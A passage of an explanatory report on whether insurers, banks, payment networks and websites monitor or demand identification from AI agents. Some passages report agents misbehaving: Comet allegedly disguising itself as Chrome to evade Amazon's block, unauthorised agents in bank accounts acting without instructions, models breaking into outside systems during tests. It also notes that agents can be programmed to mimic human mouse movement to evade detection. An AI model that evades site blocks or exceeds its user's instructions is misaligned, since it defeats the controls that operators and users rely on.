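Police may get this data too. GM doesn't need a driver's consent to comply with a lawful government request, and the order doesn't require it to delete data it needs to do so. How much the police can learn depends largely on how long a company keeps its records. California alleges that GM kept all its driving data from 2016 onwards, long after OnStar had any use for it. If GM had deleted the data from each trip after a month, an investigator looking into a protest two years earlier would have found no GM records of who drove there.

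### Is driving data fairer than a credit score?

Insurers argue that it is fairer to judge people by how they drive than by who they are. In most American states they can use credit history to set car premiums, and many also use factors such as occupation and education. Michael DeLong of the Consumer Federation of America, who criticizes how companies collect driving data, told Actuarial Review that these factors lead insurers to overcharge low-income, Black and Hispanic drivers. He thinks replacing these factors with telematics would be a "very good thing".

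An insurance trade association also objected to the FTC's five-year ban, saying it would limit competition and burden smaller insurers. The FTC's *In the Matter of General Motors LLC et al* (2026) replied that GM's drivers could still send data directly to their own insurer through an app or device. That protects the discounts but only partly answers the objection about competition. A shared database lets a careful driver take her record to a new insurer, which Italian drivers have struggled to do.

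Whether behavioural pricing makes premiums more equal depends on whether insurers use driving data instead of the older factors or alongside them. Suppose two equally careful drivers, who differ only in credit history, would ordinarily pay $1,000 and $1,500. If both earn a 20% discount for good driving, they pay $800 and $1,200. The gap shrinks by $100, but the second driver still pays 50% more. The gap would disappear only if the insurer stopped using credit history.

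The American programmes studied by Jin and Vasserman and by Soleymanian and colleagues discounted the ordinary premium, so the older factors still affected what drivers paid. Soleymanian and colleagues found a mismatch between monitoring scores and conventional ones, which suggests that driving data could correct many individual prices, but they did not test whether it narrows gaps between racial or income groups.

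Driving data could also create new inequalities. Insurers often charge more for driving late at night, which a cleaner on a night shift can't avoid. Night driving is more dangerous, so the higher price may reflect real risk, but it would still fall on people who have little control over their hours. The fairness argument for telematics is plausible, but so far it rests more on opinion than on measured results.

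### Which failures came from monitoring itself?

GM could have avoided most of the privacy harm and still given insurers what they needed. LexisNexis did not use precise locations in its driving scores, according to California's prosecutors, and Verisk built a competing product under a contract that excluded them. GM therefore failed to follow the principle of data minimisation, that a company should collect and share only what a purpose requires, when it sold data on where drivers parked. Separate consent buttons and prompt deletion of data would have prevented much of the remaining harm.

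Higher premiums are harder to blame on bad consent alone, because a driver who had knowingly joined a programme with surcharges could have received the same score and the same increase. But she would have had the chance to refuse, drive differently or correct mistakes in the data. Any monitoring produces some errors, because a sensor that detects hard braking doesn't show whether the driver was careless or avoiding a child.

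Better consent also doesn't remove the pressure to take part. Matteo Carbone, the telematics advocate, wants insurers to stop searching for damaging information and reward customers who volunteer verified data. That would prevent a repeat of the GM case, but rewarding customers for volunteering data is how unravelling starts.

With AI agents, whoever consents to monitoring may not be the person the data exposes. The software company would agree to the insurer's monitoring, and the sales manager might never be asked. To price the risk, the insurer may need to know how often the agent makes mistakes and how much it can spend. The insurer has no obvious need to know that she flew to Lisbon, but the log it receives could easily include her destination unless the contract requires the company to remove it.

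## Do insurers already reward or require monitoring of AI agents?

As of late 2026, no insurer appears to have published a discount for continuous monitoring of AI agents. Some insurers now ask companies how they use AI, and at least one specialist policy depends on repeated testing of the agent. Others are removing cover for AI from their ordinary policies, so operators can't get a discount on those policies for monitoring their agents.

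### What the exclusions remove

Most of the agent risk that insurers carry is covered by policies that never mention AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the share was over 90% in March 2026. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which sells insurance for agents, but the co-authors include people from large insurers and universities.) Insurers never priced this risk, and many now want to stop covering it.

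In January 2026, insurers got a standard way to exclude AI-related claims. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, released three optional exclusions for general liability policies, which cover a business when outsiders claim for injury or damage. One of them, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, if it arises from generative AI. The form defines generative AI as any model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", which would include most agents. The other two forms remove cover for bodily injury and property damage, and one of those also removes cover for advertising injury.

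An agent that buys forty plane tickets by mistake injures nobody, so these forms would rarely matter to its operator. A broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley would matter, because it applies to policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against directors. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of American insurance agents, quotes it as excluding "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, a presentation to Lloyd's underwriters in London, gives the full text of an exclusion with the same opening. That exclusion removes cover for claims over a chatbot's promises, poor staff training in AI, and even a legal demand that the company monitor its AI risks. Under those terms, reviewing an agent's purchases would not give its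 operator any more cover.

Nobody seems to know how many policies contain such terms. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 American states. But Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies underwriters with evidence on AI risk, told Hinton that an insurer may file an exclusion without applying it. *Viewpoint* (Phillips, 2026) makes the same point about the more than 60 insurance groups that have filed. Before the ISO forms came out, a founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately. In July 2026, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, still didn't know how many insurers had adopted them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

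### How cyber insurers are changing their policies

Insurers that cover hacking and data breaches have mostly continued to cover losses involving AI. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported in August that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policy wording after AI models broke into outside companies' systems during tests. Insurers were largely clarifying how existing terms apply to AI. QBE said its cyber policies still cover losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

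Coverage can be unclear when an agent does damage with access that its operator gave it, because cyber policies typically pay after a security event, such as an intruder getting into a network. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix weaknesses in its network, and the agent exploits one of them and exposes customer data. No hacker is involved, and the agent's initial access may have been authorised. Some insurers may decide that a costly choice by an agent working as designed isn't a cyber event.

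None of these reported changes rewards or requires monitoring, but they may give operators a reason to keep logs. According to *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026), the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM warn that companies with no record of an AI system's prompts, responses and actions in other software will be less able to establish what happened after a loss. An operator that can't show why its agent bought forty tickets may struggle to prove that its policy covers the purchase. The insurer would also want to read the logs after a claim.

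### Questions on application forms

Insurers have started to ask about AI when deciding whom to insure and on what terms. Jeremiah Sahlberg of the security consultancy Tevora says he sees insurers asking about a company's rules for using AI, its inventory of systems and its procedures for evaluating risk (Hinton, 2026, *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions*). Hopkins suggests asking who checks the AI's output, what qualifications they have and how well the system can withstand an attack. None of the suggested questions is a request for continuing data on what the system does.

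An inventory is a crude form of registration, since it tells the insurer which AI systems a company has. But the insurer often can't check it, and the company may not know about all its systems. Sahlberg says companies tend to miss personal AI accounts that staff use at work, AI features that suppliers add to approved software, and models that internal teams run themselves. A company that answers honestly can therefore still leave out risky agents, and a wrong answer may give the insurer grounds to dispute a claim.

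### Insurance tied to testing

AIUC goes further than a questionnaire by tying its insurance to a standard called AIUC-1. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Fortune (2025). To get a certificate, a company must have particular safeguards, such as filters that check whether an agent's answers are based on its sources. The agent must also reach set scores in technical tests every quarter. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the voice AI company ElevenLabs was the first to obtain a policy on this basis, and that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

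A promotional profile of AIUC in the newsletter Why You Should Join mentions coverage of up to $50 million. It says that prices depend on audit results and change with quarterly tests, so safer systems get better terms. This is the closest thing to a telematics discount for agents, but the profile gives no rates, and quarterly testing isn't continuous monitoring. The tests show how an agent handles staged tasks and attacks, not what it does for real customers. The sales manager might prefer the tests for that reason, since they don't show the insurer her trip to Lisbon.

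AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It has a reason to pass paying customers, much as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Its founders reply that AIUC would lose money on claims against certified agents, which is a fair answer if the company bears enough of the loss.

Operators who dislike testing can look for another insurer. Armilla developed a policy, sold through Lloyd's, that pays when a chatbot performs well below expectations, according to The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*. Testudo, which covers businesses that use other companies' AI, planned to do without what Big "I" calls "invasive, time-consuming audits". An insurer that demands a lot of data could lose customers to a rival that doesn't, as could also happen in the car insurance market Jin and Vasserman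 studied.

| Type of cover | Does it reward monitoring? | Does it require monitoring? | Does the insurer ask about AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability with an AI exclusion | No | No | It has little need to |
| Cyber | No published discount | No reported requirement | Increasingly, about usage rules and inventories |
| Linked to AIUC-1 | It promises better terms for better test results | It requires quarterly tests, not continuous monitoring | Yes, through an audit |

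Trout and colleagues do recommend something closer to telematics. Companies that supply AI models would tell insurers how much a customer's agents do, which tools they use and how often safety filters block them. Like GM, the model company would then hold records of its customers' behaviour that insurers want. But Trout and colleagues present this as a later stage of the market and give no example of an insurer that already prices agents this way.

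### Why agents are hard to price

To set a monitoring discount, an insurer needs to know how much monitoring reduces claims. Suppose an insurer covers 500 operators, each with a 2% chance of making a claim in a year, and monitors a random half of them. If monitoring halves their risk, the monitored group will average 2.5 claims a year and the other group five. With so few claims, chance alone often produces a gap that large. It would take about five years for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Jin and Vasserman could measure a smaller effect in months because they had data on hundreds of thousands of drivers.

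Five years is too long for this technology. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. An operator may also switch models or give its agent new tools during a policy year, so one year's claims may not predict the next year's. The existing record is also sparse. Failures may go unnoticed because a malfunctioning agent can keep producing plausible results, and public databases rarely give the cost of an incident.

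Many agents can also fail together, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose 1,000 operators each have a 1% chance per year of causing a €100,000 loss. If their failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay €1 million a year and will almost never pay more than €2 million. If they all rely on one model with a 1% chance of failing for everyone, the expected cost is still €1 million, but the insurer owes €100 million in a year when the model fails. Monitoring each operator's conduct does little to prevent that, because the fault is in the model they share.

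Insurers have, unsurprisingly, started with exclusions and checklists, because telematics-style pricing needs a known link between behaviour and losses, which they lack. An exclusion spares the insurer from estimating the risk, and a checklist costs little and works for every applicant.

Exclusions could still lead to more data collection. If a policy covers an operator's mistakes but not failures of the underlying model, someone has to work out which caused the loss. According to Trout and colleagues, this may require rerunning prompts on the model alone and checking the operator's instructions and data. Without detailed logs, the insurer would find it hard to enforce the exclusion.

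A shortage of claims doesn't make pricing impossible, either. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test results in place of a claims history, and they cite nuclear power as an encouraging precedent. With very little data, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years, which a later study found to be roughly right. A government report of the time had estimated one in 20,000. But estimating the average risk of a reactor is easier than deciding how much less a monitored operator of AI agents should pay than an unmonitored one.

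### How a recommended control became a condition

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for what might happen next. Insurers long recommended multi-factor authentication (MFA) before they began to require it, according to the security company HYPR. MFA makes people prove their identity in a second way when they log in, such as with a code from their phone.

Insurers began requiring multi-factor authentication (MFA) around 2021, when demand for cyber insurance was growing and attacks were pushing up its price. GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2021), a report by the US Congress's auditor, found that the share of one global broker's clients with cyber cover rose from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, then surged. In May 2021, Tech Newsday's *Cyber Insurers Now Demanding Corporations Have MFA* (2021) reported that several North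 American insurers were refusing applicants without MFA. Two months later, Okta's *Cyber Insurance Providers Are Now Requiring Multi-Factor Authentication* (2021) described it as the latest requirement from many insurers, though Okta sells the technology. The requirement still varies, and Insureon's *Multi-factor authentication (MFA) cyber insurance requirement* tells small businesses that they may need MFA, depending on their industry and insurer.

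Cyber insurers' shift to requiring multi-factor authentication (MFA) doesn't look like unravelling. They offer discounts of up to 25% for strong security, but with MFA they quickly went from recommending it to refusing applicants without it. They were losing money on claims while more companies wanted cover, so they could turn applicants away. If monitoring of AI agents follows the same course, insurers could require it soon after a run of expensive claims, even if they don't offer a discount first.

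*Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance*, published by the law firm Browne Jacobson in August 2026, suggests that operators without monitoring might have to bear more of each loss, accept lower limits or go without cover. That is a forecast, and the comparison with multi-factor authentication (MFA) is loose. An insurer can ask about MFA with a yes-or-no question, and the answer reveals nothing about a company's customers. Monitoring an agent costs more, varies in quality and can expose what each user asked for. Cyber insurers do scan policyholders' systems continuously for weaknesses, but a scan from outside wouldn't show what an agent was buying.

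### Did the requirements reduce losses?

The evidence that cyber insurers' requirements made companies safer is weak. Trout and colleagues compared the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups by loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims. The quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios consistently had ratios more than 20% below the market's. The gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points when ransomware surged, which Trout and colleagues take as a sign that careful selection and security requirements work. But they also used loss ratios to sort the insurers into those groups, so luck alone would produce a gap. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio without making any company safer, by charging more or choosing safer customers.

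Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses, which found that insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years while losses across the economy rose by 250%. This is more encouraging, although the companies that bought insurance may already have been improving their security. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt whether cyber insurers reduce harm, partly because insurance can encourage criminals. None of this evidence separates improvements in behaviour from the tendency of safer customers to sign up, as Jin and Vasserman's did for drivers.

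Even if MFA did prevent hacking, the same checklist would do little for agents. Hinton reports that Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents and judged that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them. MFA can't show whether an agent should have bought forty tickets after the right person logged in and started it.

### Can insurers act as regulators?

Some researchers want insurance to do part of a regulator's job. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues argue in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024) that linking premiums to safety standards and certificates would give AI developers a financial reason to be careful. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, similarly argues that insurers should reward good risk management instead of excluding AI from coverage. Trout and colleagues add that an insurer has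 more at stake than an ordinary auditor because it has to pay when an agent it approved causes a loss.

Insurers have encouraged safer practices in other industries. American anaesthetists and their insurers pooled records of malpractice claims to work out what had gone wrong, then developed safer practices. Doctors who adopted them got 15% to 25% off their premiums. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of that was due to insurance. In 1894, property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment. No law required its safety mark, but insurers and shops came to use it to decide which products to cover and stock. Building codes later began to refer to its standards, and this incentive creep probably saved lives.

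Sceptics can point out that an insurer has little financial reason to prevent harm that nobody can sue over, that exceeds the policy's limit or that the policy excludes. It also gains little from research that helps its rivals just as much. Cyber insurers kept their claims data to themselves for years, and the large ones set up a shared service only in 2021. When cover is plentiful, insurers find it harder to insist on precautions, because customers can go to a less demanding competitor. Private insurers could cover almost none of the largest possible disasters, which Trout and colleagues put at more than $50 billion.

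Much therefore depends on the law. Weil and colleagues don't expect the market to manage alone, so they want some AI companies to be liable for harm even without proof of carelessness, and insurance to be compulsory for certain uses. Trout and colleagues credit insurers with helping to halve American workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, but legislators had already clarified employers' liability and required employers to insure their workers. Insurers seem good at spreading a precaution once somebody has shown it works. It is less clear that they would discover on their own which kinds of agent monitoring prevent losses, especially if each keeps its claims data secret.

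### Who would feel the pressure first

Insurers have the most influence over businesses that can't operate without cover. Builders are an early example, because their clients' contracts often require liability insurance. Builders already use AI for estimates, schedules and safety. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the ISO exclusion could affect whether a builder complies with its contracts and qualifies to bid for work. If a client objects to the exclusion, the builder could negotiate to have it removed, stop using the tools or buy specialist cover. That cover might require testing, so the exclusion could lead to testing without requiring it directly.

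Doctors and lawyers are in a similar position, since many must carry professional insurance by law or under their profession's rules. Trout and colleagues find that demand for AI cover is concentrated among technology suppliers, companies with private investors, and the financial, legal and medical professions. Software companies that sell agents to large businesses may feel the pressure first, because a customer can demand proof of insurance before signing a contract. A hobbyist who runs a booking agent on a laptop doesn't need insurance for it, so an insurer can't make her accept monitoring.

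## Who already refuses unidentified AI agents?

Several large American banks and brokers block AI agents that log in with a customer's password. These blocks became public in October 2026. Most of these firms would also block an agent that identified itself, so their policies are closer to a ban than to a registration requirement. Card networks and web security companies have built ways for an agent to prove who runs it, but agents without that proof can still use much of the web.

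### What the banks blocked

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, book travel and comment on its user's finances. On 13 October Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, told investors that the bank would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. "You don't want rogue agents," he said (Hong, *'You don't want rogue agents'*, 2026). Citi, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab described similar limits the same week, according to *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026).

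These firms have mainly blocked agents from logging in as the customer and moving money. They still allow some agents to read account data through open banking, in which a bank, with the customer's permission, shares data with another company through a dedicated channel. Muse users can connect their accounts this way through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks.

| Firm | Outside agents that log in as the customer | What the firm allows |
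|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks those it detects | Data sharing through open-banking providers |
| Citi | Does not allow them to log in or make transactions | Read-only data through certain open-banking providers |
| Bank of America | Limits them while it works out who is liable for payments | Reading balances through authorised connections |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks those it detects | Its own assistant, and approved connections that cannot move money |
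| Morgan Stanley | Blocks them, according to unnamed sources | No approved route described |
| Wells Fargo | Does not ban them, but may block particular tools | Use of outside agents at the customer's risk |
| Robinhood | Offers a connection for outside agents instead | Trades and card purchases without approval of each one |

Reports conflict most about Wells Fargo. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* lists it among the banks blocking agents. But Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) explains what happens when a customer uses an outside agent and reserves the right to block "certain" tools. The bank's own terms are better evidence, and they don't amount to a ban.

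Bank of America's position is less absolute than Citi's. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account and is working with agent providers on how to trace payments and assign liability. It could still admit agents later.

Schwab already admits some AI agents. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that clients increasingly trade through AI models (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Those models connect through a channel that Schwab controls, so it can decide when they get access and what they may do. For financial advisers, it has approved a version of Anthropic's Claude that can read data but can't act on it.

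### Agents that still get in

Banks have not kept every agent out. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that major banks were finding unauthorised agents inside customer accounts. Customers had usually shared their usernames and passwords, which most banks forbid. Some agents had also phoned call centres or appeared to act without instructions from their users.

Banks often couldn't tell whether the user had asked for a particular action. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to distinguish an agent with permission from one that had broken in.

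The evidence for these intrusions comes from unnamed sources. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley told Axios it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms, and that Reuters could not immediately verify the detections. It is easy to believe that customers share passwords with agents, but the claim that agents then exceed their instructions needs more evidence, particularly as the banks say they can't see those instructions.

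Schwab has given the only public count. Wurster said that a particular agent might try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week, which is very few for a broker of Schwab's size, and concluded that clients have little interest in handing over their credentials. But Schwab can count only the attempts it recognises, so its count leaves out any agent that passes for a customer.

### Making the customer pay

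Some banks have changed their terms so that customers bear the losses if an agent goes wrong. Citi's revised terms treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent, according to a Korean news report (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*). The report also names JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens.

Wells Fargo's change took effect on 24 November. In its summary for customers, the bank says it "may" treat an agent's requests as theirs. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a firmer clause from the agreement itself, under which the bank deems an agent's transactions authorised by the customer "without further verification". Customers must also monitor their agents.

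Suppose the sales manager keeps $8,000 in her account, and there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that a faulty or hacked agent will empty it. Her expected loss is only $8 a year, which she may accept for the convenience, but she would struggle to absorb losing $8,000. Under these terms, using an agent therefore carries a financial risk that is easy to overlook.

In its summary, Wells Fargo does not promise better treatment for an agent that identifies itself, so for now the manager takes the same risk with a well-documented agent as with an anonymous one. A bank could encourage registration by covering part of any loss a registered agent causes, much as insurers discount premiums for monitored drivers.

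These terms may change. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

### Would identification open the door?

A ban and an identity check can produce the same refusal, but an agent with the right credential can pass an identity check. At Citi, no credential would let an outside agent log in and make a payment. At Schwab, an agent can trade through an approved connection, but no credential would let it move money.

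In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, Daly (2026) suggests that digital identities may address many of the problems with rogue agents. They would help a bank distinguish a known operator's agent from an intruder, but would do less about an honest agent that misunderstands its user, or about who pays for the mistake.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep out agents that work perfectly. An agent could move a customer's idle cash from an account paying almost nothing to one paying 3% or more. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and Albu reports an estimate that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving idle cash, according to PYMNTS.

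The access model described earlier predicts that banks will refuse unregistered agents early, because a single bad visit can be so expensive. But a bank would also refuse them if it wanted to keep customers from moving their deposits elsewhere. The two motives should become easier to tell apart once agents can identify themselves reliably and someone has agreed to cover their mistakes. A bank worried mainly about fraud should then let agents make transfers, while a bank worried about losing deposits would still find reasons to refuse.

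Other financial firms already allow outside AI agents. Robinhood announced in May 2026 that investors could connect them to trade shares and make card purchases. The German bank Scalable Capital lets customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but Hong reports that customers must approve each trade and that the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. These limits reduce the damage an agent can do, regardless of who runs it.

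### How an agent proves who runs it

Web Bot Auth is a proposed internet standard that uses digital signatures to identify automated visitors to websites. These signatures are much harder to fake than the label a browser or bot normally sends with each request, because any program can label itself as Chrome or as a well-known company's agent.

When the sales manager's agent visits the airline's website, the process works like this:

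1. In advance, the software company that runs the agent creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, the company's software signs part of the request with the private key. The signed part includes the airline's web address and the times at which the signature begins and expires.
3. The airline, or a security company working for it, looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the signed part or used a different private key.
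4. The airline decides whether it trusts the company that published the key.
5. It then admits the agent, limits what it can do, asks the user to confirm something or refuses the request.

Because the signed part includes the airline's address, a thief who copied the request couldn't use it at a hotel's website. The thief might be able to reuse it at the airline until the signature expired, so signatures should last only a few minutes.

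The signature proves that someone with the software company's private key made the request. It doesn't show that the manager wanted the ticket, or that the agent is good at buying tickets. To check those things, the airline needs what businesses have started to call Know Your Agent checks, named after the "know your customer" checks banks run on people. Loosemore's briefing, described earlier, adds a check on the user's permission and a limit on what the agent may spend.

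Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up roughly a fifth of all websites, introduced a category called "signed agents" in August 2025. The category began with a few agents and agent platforms, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. An agent's operator applies to Cloudflare, which checks the agent's signatures and adds it to a list. Website owners can then write rules that treat listed agents differently from unknown bots.

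Signing mostly takes engineering time from the operator. The signature reveals the operator's name but doesn't have to reveal the user's. Leaving out the user's name protects the sales manager's privacy, but the airline would also need an instance ID of the kind Chan and colleagues proposed to block one faulty agent without blocking all of ChatGPT's users.

A hobbyist could publish a key on her personal website, and her signature would be as mathematically valid as OpenAI's, but an airline would have no reason to trust her. A signature therefore helps only if somebody maintains a list of trusted signers, and whoever maintains a widely used list could end up deciding which agents websites accept.

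### Payment networks and business identities

Visa and Mastercard have each built a programme for agents that buy things. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare and published in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature. An approved agent can prove to a shop that it is there to browse or pay, and pass on information that helps the shop recognise a returning customer.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, requires agents to register and pass verification before they can make payments through it. Instead of the card number, the agent uses a token, a substitute number that the network can tie to a particular agent and to the user's permission. If the manager's token worked only for this agent and only up to €400, a thief who stole it would get much less than with her card number. Visa also uses tokens for agents.

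An agent can still buy things outside these programmes, because neither network's programme requires every agent that pays by card to register. If the agent enters the manager's card number on an ordinary checkout page, the payment may go through like any other, though the shop might stop it as suspected fraud.

The Agent Name Service works at an earlier stage, when one agent is looking for another. Its designers modelled it on the internet's domain name system, which translates a name such as example.com into the location of a server. A registry gives each agent a name and a certificate, so others can find it and check that it controls the name. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, has built a version that ties agents to domains. Someone can own a domain without revealing much about who they are, so a name in this registry is weaker evidence of who is responsible for the agent than a company's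 legal identity would be.

The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier, or vLEI, supplies that legal identity. Financial firms already use Legal Entity Identifiers, 20-character codes for organisations. A vLEI is a signed digital credential based on that code. It lets a computer check that an organisation exists and that a particular person has authority to act for it. If that person signs a permission for an agent, a supplier can trace the agent's authority back to the organisation.

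| Scheme | Who admits an agent | What it costs the operator | What others learn | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's signed agents | Cloudflare lists it and each website decides | Mostly engineering time | The operator | Sites may treat the agent as an unknown bot |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa approves it and each shop decides | Approval and technical work | That Visa approved the agent, its purpose and perhaps the customer | The agent can try an ordinary checkout |
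| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Mastercard registers it | Registration and technical work | The agent and the permission behind a payment | The agent can try an ordinary checkout |
| Agent Name Service | A registry issues the name | Usually a domain name and setup | The agent's name, domain and functions | Other agents may not find it or trust it |
| vLEI | An approved issuer checks the organisation | Yearly fees for the identifier and credential | The organisation and who acts for it | The other party must check by other means |

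A private individual can't normally get a Legal Entity Identifier, because the system is for organisations and people acting as businesses. If shops required a vLEI, the hobbyist would have to form a business or use somebody else's agent. She could get a Web Bot Auth key or a domain name much more easily.

Another scheme, Poppy, is a protocol that Meta is developing with Sierra, a customer service company. It would cover how a personal agent identifies itself, gets the customer's permission and deals with a business. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, writes that some of the banks blocking agents are helping to design Meta's official route for agent access. If so, some banks may see their bans as temporary and expect to replace them with an identity check.

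### Can a website refuse an agent its customer has invited?

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tests whether a customer's permission is enough for an AI agent to use Amazon's site. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can shop for its user. Amazon sued in federal court in California in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and evaded a technical block. Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself and to stay off the site if Amazon refused it access.

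Perplexity replied that a user's agent should have the same access as the user. On that view, a shopper who can lawfully log in can have software do it for her, just as she could ask a friend to pick something up from a shop. Perplexity also accused Amazon of wanting customers to keep seeing its advertisements, which an agent would ignore.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It barred the agent in Perplexity's Comet from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. Chesney found that Amazon was likely to show that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. About a week later, an appeals court suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's challenge.

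Under Judge Chesney's reasoning, a website can exclude an agent even if the site's own customer has authorized it. A site that may exclude an agent can presumably also admit it on conditions, such as a signature or registration. Banks could make the same argument, since their customers also hand over passwords without the bank's consent. But an injunction at this stage depends on who is likely to win, and the order concerned areas behind a login, so it does not establish a general right to demand identification from every agent that views a public page.

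The ruling also shows why identification alone may not satisfy an operator. If Comet had identified itself, Amazon could have blocked it more easily. An agent has a reason to identify itself only when doing so gets it better access than hiding its identity would.

### What happened when Gmail demanded authentication

Email has already been through this change. Anyone can put a false sender's address on an email, so engineers developed standards for checking where a message came from. SPF lets a domain's owner list the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM has the sender sign each message, using the same basic method as Web Bot Auth. DMARC lets the domain's owner tell email services what to do with messages that fail these checks.

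For years, these methods were optional. In February 2024, Google began requiring all three from anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. It also required bulk senders of marketing email to offer an easy way to unsubscribe and to keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time. Senders that didn't comply risked having their messages delayed, rejected or sent to spam.

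Google later reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. If both figures describe the same traffic, the total fell from about 408 billion to 143 billion. Google had begun requiring some form of authentication in 2022 and then reported a 75% fall, so the 2024 rules sped up a change that was already under way.

No law required any of this, but authentication became effectively mandatory for bulk senders. A newsletter publisher that refused to authenticate its messages would lose reliable access to well over a billion Gmail accounts, and its readers were unlikely to change email provider for its sake. This fits the prediction that a dominant gatekeeper can impose a condition early, because the senders it turns away will comply and come back.

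The email rules were easier to accept than similar rules for agents might be, for two reasons. They required proof of a domain, which costs little and needn't reveal a person's name. They also required much less of someone writing to a few friends than of bulk senders. A payment network could set a similar threshold by requiring registration only from operators whose agents make thousands of purchases a day.

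The fall in unauthenticated email shows that a gatekeeper can make nearly every sender of any size adopt a technical standard. It does not measure how much fraud Google prevented, because spammers can also buy domains and authenticate their messages.

### The agent in the user's own browser

An access condition works only if the website can recognise an agent. When an agent runs on a company's servers, the site may notice that the visit comes from a data centre, but an agent in the user's own browser gives no such clue. The site can still look for unusually fast clicks or odd mouse movements, but an operator can program an agent to slow down and move the mouse less regularly.

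Even a good detector will make many mistakes when agents are rare. Suppose a bank has a million logins a day, of which 1% come from agents. Its detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. It will stop 9,000 agents but also 9,900 people. The bank could flag fewer people by setting a stricter threshold, but more agents would then get through.

Criminals have even less reason to declare their agents than Perplexity did. Hong cites a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records. Requiring signatures wouldn't make such agents sign. It would help only if enough legitimate agents signed that a site could treat all other automated traffic as hostile, and if the site could recognise that traffic as automated.

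A bank can avoid part of this problem by checking the transaction instead of the visitor. If it asks the customer to approve each large transfer on her phone, it doesn't need to know whether she or her agent filled in the form. The Wells Fargo update that introduced the terms on agents also covers biometric checks, trusted devices and approvals through its app. These measures apply to all customers, including those who have never used an agent, and they make agents less convenient. They also fail if the agent controls the phone and can approve its own request.

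### How each sector does on the four-part test

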